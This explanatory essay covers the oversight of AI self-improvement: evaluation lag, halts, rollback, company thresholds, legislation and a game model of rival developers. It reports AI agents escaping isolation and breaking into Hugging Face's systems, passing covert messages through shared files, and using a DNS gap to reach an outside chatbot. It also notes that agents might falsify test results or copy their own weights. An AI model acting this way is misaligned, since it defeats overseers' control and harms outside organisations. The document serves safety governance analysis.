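Evolving judges must be checked against something fixed, usually human decisions. Measuring a single judge's accuracy to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,070 independent cases, which is manageable. But every new judge must be measured again, and so must an old judge when candidates start to do things that the reference cases don't include. A laboratory that improved quickly would need new expert decisions at the same rate, but its experts would work no faster than before.

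The reference judgements also have to be good. If people match expert labels only 77% of the time, as in the estimate for safety proposals, then a judge that agrees with one person's choices may be copying that person's mistakes. A system can also influence people as well as programs, as the customer-service agent did with refunds. Reference judgements are safer when they come from people who see the whole outcome, including any harm to others, and who have nothing to gain from the system.

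## Speed limits, halts, rollback and policy thresholds

Even a developer who can't predict what the next version will do can limit how far development runs between evaluations, how long a system keeps acting after an alarm, and how much of each gain reaches the successor. These limits also give some protection after a gate has accepted a bad candidate.

### How far a system moves between evaluations

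In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rise in the best score on its capability index at about 14 points a year. A laboratory that evaluates its models every three months can therefore gain

14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points

before the next evaluation starts. At twice that rate, the gain is 7 points. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8.

An evaluation also takes time. If capability rises by g points a year, evaluations start every T years and each takes d years, the latest results can be out of date by up to

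g(T + d)

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If the laboratory started an evaluation of that length every 13 weeks, the results could be 6.5 points out of date at the normal rate and 13 at twice the rate. To keep the gap to 6.5 points at twice the rate, it would have to start a new evaluation every week. Shorter evaluations would be more practical but would probably find less.

A speed limit makes development wait for evaluation. Suppose a laboratory must stop after each gain of 3.5 points until an eleven-week evaluation is complete. At 28 points a year, each gain takes 6.5 weeks, so a full cycle lasts 17.5 weeks and progress falls to about 10 points a year. A faster evaluation would raise the limit, which gives the laboratory a reason to invest in better tests.

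A limit in index points restricts only what the index measures. The models that became malicious after training on insecure code changed within a few dozen training steps, and a capability index might not have moved at all. A laboratory would therefore also need to count things like training steps or new permissions.

The timing also has to cover models that the public never uses. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that government institutes in the US and UK tested models only before external release. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A delay like this protects customers, but the model can go on improving its successor if staff can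 still use it for research.

### Halting a run

OpenAI had to stop its models several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. The same month, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that agents meant to be separate left each other messages as files in a shared software store. The store failed on July 4, and OpenAI began its security response the next day.

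In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also set a rule for the most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The next escape came on September 20, when an agent was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

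OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring worked and gave staff the chance to intervene.

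The pause lasted until October 1. OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of the network. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, and frontier training now runs without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. At 14 index points a year, eleven days of progress amount to about 0.4 points, so the pause was useful for the repairs but did little to slow progress.

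#### Stopping output within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay occurs because computers store their permission to run a model for a short time before checking it again. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so a halt works even if the researcher included no stop function in the job. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. This is the safer default because an agent that disabled the system would cut off its own output.

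The 35 seconds start only after somebody has decided to stop. In the September incident, detection and decision took about two and three quarter hours. A 35-second halt would have added only about a third of one percent, so faster decisions would have helped far more than a faster halt. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human decision in that case. Automatic stops are harder to arrange for subtler problems, such as an agent that slightly falsifies its test results.

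The number of agents also matters. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each took an action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and almost ten million in two and three-quarter hours.

A halt also depends on a monitor detecting the problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. METR and Redwood Research, which tested the company's defences, reported several further weaknesses in October, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*.

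### What rollback restores

Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. The developer needs a complete copy of the earlier version, including its prompts, tools, memory and weights, and has to know roughly when the fault began.

Suppose a laboratory accepts one update a week and audits the system every four weeks. If the first update after an audit contains a fault, the laboratory will have built three more updates on it by the next audit. Rolling back to the audited version removes all four. The laboratory can't simply reapply the other three, because it tested them in combination with the faulty one.

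A fault can also survive outside the model version that contained it. The agents in the July incident left files in a shared store, and restoring their weights would not have deleted those files. If a faulty model wrote training data for its successor, the developer has to find and remove that data as well.

Rollback can't reverse what a model has already done outside the laboratory, such as sending an email or stealing a password. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents, and reloading an older model did not undo what those agents had done. The worst case is an agent that copies its own weights to an outside server. Clymer and colleagues point out that such a copy could keep improving itself even after the laboratory's own version was back to normal.

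A developer can make more actions reversible by delaying them. If outgoing messages wait in a queue for 20 minutes, and detection and stopping together take 16, a halt can cancel every message the agent sent after the problem began. With the delays of September 20, the queue would have needed to hold messages for nearly three hours. A wait that long would be acceptable for releasing software but too long for an agent that has to answer customers.

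### A gate as a brake

A gate that rejects useful changes also weakens the feedback that drives self-improvement. In Burtsev's notation, R = χa/σ, where χ is the share of each gain that gets through the development pipeline. Suppose a/σ is 1.25. Cutting χ from 0.9 to 0.7 changes R from

0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 to 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875

The laboratory goes from above the threshold to below it with no change in the AI. The crossing is at χ = 0.8.

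To cut χ this far, the gate has to block 22% of the gains that used to get through, which is different from rejecting 22% of candidates. The TRUST gate, for example, rejected most improving candidates without reducing the final gain. A laboratory that counted rejections could therefore badly overestimate how much its gate slows improvement.

Delay slows the growth of a gain but doesn't change χ or R, because a candidate that a reviewer holds for six months and then accepts still delivers its gain. At R = 1.125, a gain takes at least 2.9 years to double with a half-year development cycle and at least 5.9 years with a full-year cycle. A rejection may also turn out to be only a delay, if the proposer finds a safer way to make the same improvement.

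#### Why the brake may not hold

In Burtsev's model, a good gate does little to slow self-improvement, because efficient review leaves χ high. Suppose a gate blocks every unsafe candidate and passes 95% of the gains from safe ones, and the unsafe ones contribute no gains. χ then falls only from 0.9 to 0.855, and R is still 1.07. A laboratory that wanted R below 1 would have to reject changes it believed to be safe, and its staff would face constant pressure to stop.

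χ may fall without any policy when work piles up, because reviewers and secure computers can handle only so much. If people can review 100 candidates a month and AI starts to produce 200, half of the potential gains may wait or disappear. But the company has every reason to remove this bottleneck, for instance by letting AI do the reviewing.

The brake must also tighten as AI becomes more useful to research. If a/σ rose from 1.25 to 1.5, a χ of 0.7 would give an R of 1.05.

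Other laboratories can make the brake ineffective. Three laboratories that each have an R of 0.875 form a supercritical group if a unit gain at any one of them produces 0.07 units at each of the others, because the group's R is then 0.875 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 1.015. If only one laboratory brakes, the group's R can't fall below the highest R of any single laboratory.

### Company thresholds

Many companies have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine company policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table gives the thresholds for AI research capabilities in these three companies' 2025 policies.

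| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What had to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Lower: strong security. Higher: a halt to further development until the company has defined adequate safeguards |
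| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | AI dramatically accelerates the growth of effective computing power | Lower: stronger security and a written case about misalignment. Higher: security against state-level theft |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling it | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Security that rises with each level, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |

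AI companies' safety policies change often. Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026 with one built around regular risk reports. In May 2026, OpenAI still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but in August it said it would revise the framework.

The companies rely on evidence such as benchmark tasks, expert studies, staff surveys and measurements of how fast their models improve. None of the thresholds in the table refers to R. A company can double its pace by buying more computers, so it could reach Google DeepMind's lower threshold while R was well below 1. Amplification is slow near R = 1, so another company could have an R above 1 for years without doubling its pace.

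Some thresholds also trigger late. OpenAI's higher threshold is met if progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If the normal rate is 14 index points a year, three months at five times that rate would add 17.5 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The threshold can also be met by developing a superhuman AI researcher. That test is meant to give earlier warning, but people would have to agree that a system qualified.

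OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, concludes that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released the model rather than stopping work on it.

#### Two thresholds from a workshop

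Clymer and colleagues describe two thresholds that 20 experts generally agreed on at a workshop. A laboratory crosses one of them when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If agents multiply the output of research labour by k, losing them removes a share 1 − 1/k of that output, which is more than half if k is above 2. Cotra estimates that labour at Anthropic is sped up about tenfold, so by this rough calculation Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. By the time they cross this threshold, according to the paper, developers should understand every safety-critical detail of how they train and test their systems, and should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power.

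A laboratory crosses the other threshold, which concerns speed, when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and the help of only a handful of people. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By the time this threshold is crossed, developers should be telling their governments promptly about new dangers and be able to protect their software from the most capable attackers.

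The paper calls these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". In April 2025 it warned that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, which means until after April 2027. A laboratory that crossed the first threshold in 2026 therefore did so before most of them could have been ready.

### Whether anyone can show that a loop is below the threshold

A rule could require a developer to show that R is below 1 before continuing, but nobody can yet do this convincingly. Burtsev observes that current evaluations measure parts of the loop, such as coding or replicating papers, but don't measure how much an improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

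*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) comes closer with what it calls an ignition test. One group of runs used a human-designed agent to drive the improvement process, and the other used AIDE₄₇, an agent the process had discovered. Both groups started by improving the same agent, so any difference in results should come from the driver. Each group had three runs of 50 steps. The discovered agent was not obviously worse at driving the process, but the paper calls the comparison inconclusive.

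Three runs are very few. Suppose the final scores vary by 10 points from run to run (one standard deviation) and the better driver is really worth 5 points. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

16 × (10/5)² = 64

At the scale of a whole laboratory, where each run is a new generation of models, nobody could afford this.

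A laboratory that measured its R as 0.8 would need a standard error below about 0.12 to rule out a value of 1 with 95% confidence. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is too imprecise to show whether R is above or below 1. A laboratory's estimate would also become outdated as the AI improved, and it wouldn't cover gains from other laboratories.

Chen and colleagues call measurement good enough for governance the "most underpopulated niche" in their survey of research on self-improvement. Until such measurement exists, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A rule that requires developers to show that R is below 1 before they continue is in effect a ban, while a rule that requires regulators to show that R is above 1 before they intervene will never take effect.

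OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more modest requirement that developers document their safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past incidents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. Developers can document isolation and monitoring, which they can test, without determining the value of R.

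### Legislation and the problem of definition

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The magazine Reason, which reported these details, argued that the September bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law.

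A ban on recursive self-improvement would also be hard to define. Conitzer asked an ordinary commercial AI to train a language model from scratch. It built a small one from a single prompt and, when asked, tried a series of improvements. The result was far weaker than the AI that made it, so few people would want to ban this kind of experiment. But a law against AI that trains and improves AI would cover it unless the law also set a minimum scale or capability.

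Human approval is another possible dividing line. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Conitzer compares the problem to a judge who hardly ever overrules a computer that labels a defendant "high-risk". An engineer could likewise satisfy the wording of the rule by approving whatever a more capable AI recommends.

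The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has begun a project on these questions. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations makes sense because the same model is more dangerous in a loop that can change its own evaluator than in one where people control the tests. It would also be much easier for a regulator to check who has permission to edit a file than to estimate R.

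### Starting when a rival may start

Even a developer that considers self-improvement dangerous may go ahead because it expects a rival to. Conitzer models this choice as a game in which two developers each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to both. In one version the damage adds up, so two processes cause 2r. In the other, two processes are no more dangerous than one, which would be the case if such AI either always ended in disaster or never did.

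The table shows one developer's payoff.

| Damage from two processes | r | Both start | It starts alone | Only the rival starts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Start |
| Adds up | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Start |
| Adds up | 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Don't start |
| Doesn't add up | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Do what the rival does |

If neither starts, both get 0. At r = 1/4, starting is good for both. At r = 3/4, each does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, both get −1/2 instead of 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever damage adds up and r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is above 1, starting harms even the developer that starts.

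When damage isn't additive and r is 3/2, the developer's best choice depends on the rival. If the rival holds back, so should the developer. If the rival has already started, the danger exists anyway, and starting at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer thinks it is closer to the argument that AI companies sometimes give, and illustrates it with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because the other does, though neither would if they lived there alone. They may have formed the habit when the candles were small.

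Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions. To extend the model, suppose a second process adds a fraction s of the original damage. Once the rival has started, the net gain from following it is 1 − sr. At r = 3/2, this is positive if s is below 2/3. The argument that "they will do it anyway" therefore depends on how much danger a second process adds. A second process might add a lot if the two systems could fail in different ways.

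The two games require different agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at r = 3/4, a developer gains 1/4 by starting, whether or not the rival starts, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4. In the Stag Hunt, each developer wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable information about the rival may be enough. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for both kinds of government measures, some to change incentives and others to help with monitoring and coordination.

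The model leaves out any advantage from being first and assumes that both developers agree about the risk. A developer that estimates r at 1/4 will start in either version, however worried its rival is. Conitzer acknowledges that no single button starts self-improvement, but suggests that people could create a clear decision point by defining a red line. A company threshold could serve as that line if several companies adopted the same one.

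So far, the leading AI companies have not coordinated a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 about the idea of coordinating a voluntary one with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic had responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). The leading companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, but neither the letter nor these statements commit them to stop.

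### The case against strict limits

Anthropic has a serious reason for not pausing. If a company's safeguards work, a pause delays development without preventing harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic supported its position with a 186-page risk report. But OpenAI also had a safety case in September, and one of the case's two main assumptions was false. A company's confidence in its safeguards deserves more weight when outsiders have tried to break them.

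A second objection is that the danger may never materialise. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and say that their higher threshold may never be crossed. Even if research accelerates, the rest of the world may change slowly. Conitzer quotes an Anthropic essay arguing that drug trials, elections and friendships would still take as long as they do now. This is a good reason to doubt that society would transform overnight, but it is less reassuring about hacking, since the July incident happened entirely at computer speed.

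Strict limits can also hinder safety work. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations as well as training, so for eleven days the company couldn't run its usual tests on its most capable models. The company expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other AI. It argues that defenders have a brief opportunity to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools, and a long general pause could waste that opportunity. After the August changes, OpenAI moved safety research to its new secure systems first, which suggests that developers can exempt the work that would allow a halt to end.

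One argument against halting is that if only the most careful developers slow down, the least careful may take the lead. In Conitzer's game, this argument has force when a second process adds little danger, but not when r is above 1 and the damage adds up, because starting a second process then makes things worse for everybody, including the developer that starts it.

These objections are strongest against a broad and lasting ban, whose drawbacks are certain but whose benefits depend on an R that nobody can measure. They are much weaker against a fast halt. A laboratory with 20 false alarms a month, each stopping a training run for half an hour, would lose ten hours, or about 1.4% of its training time.
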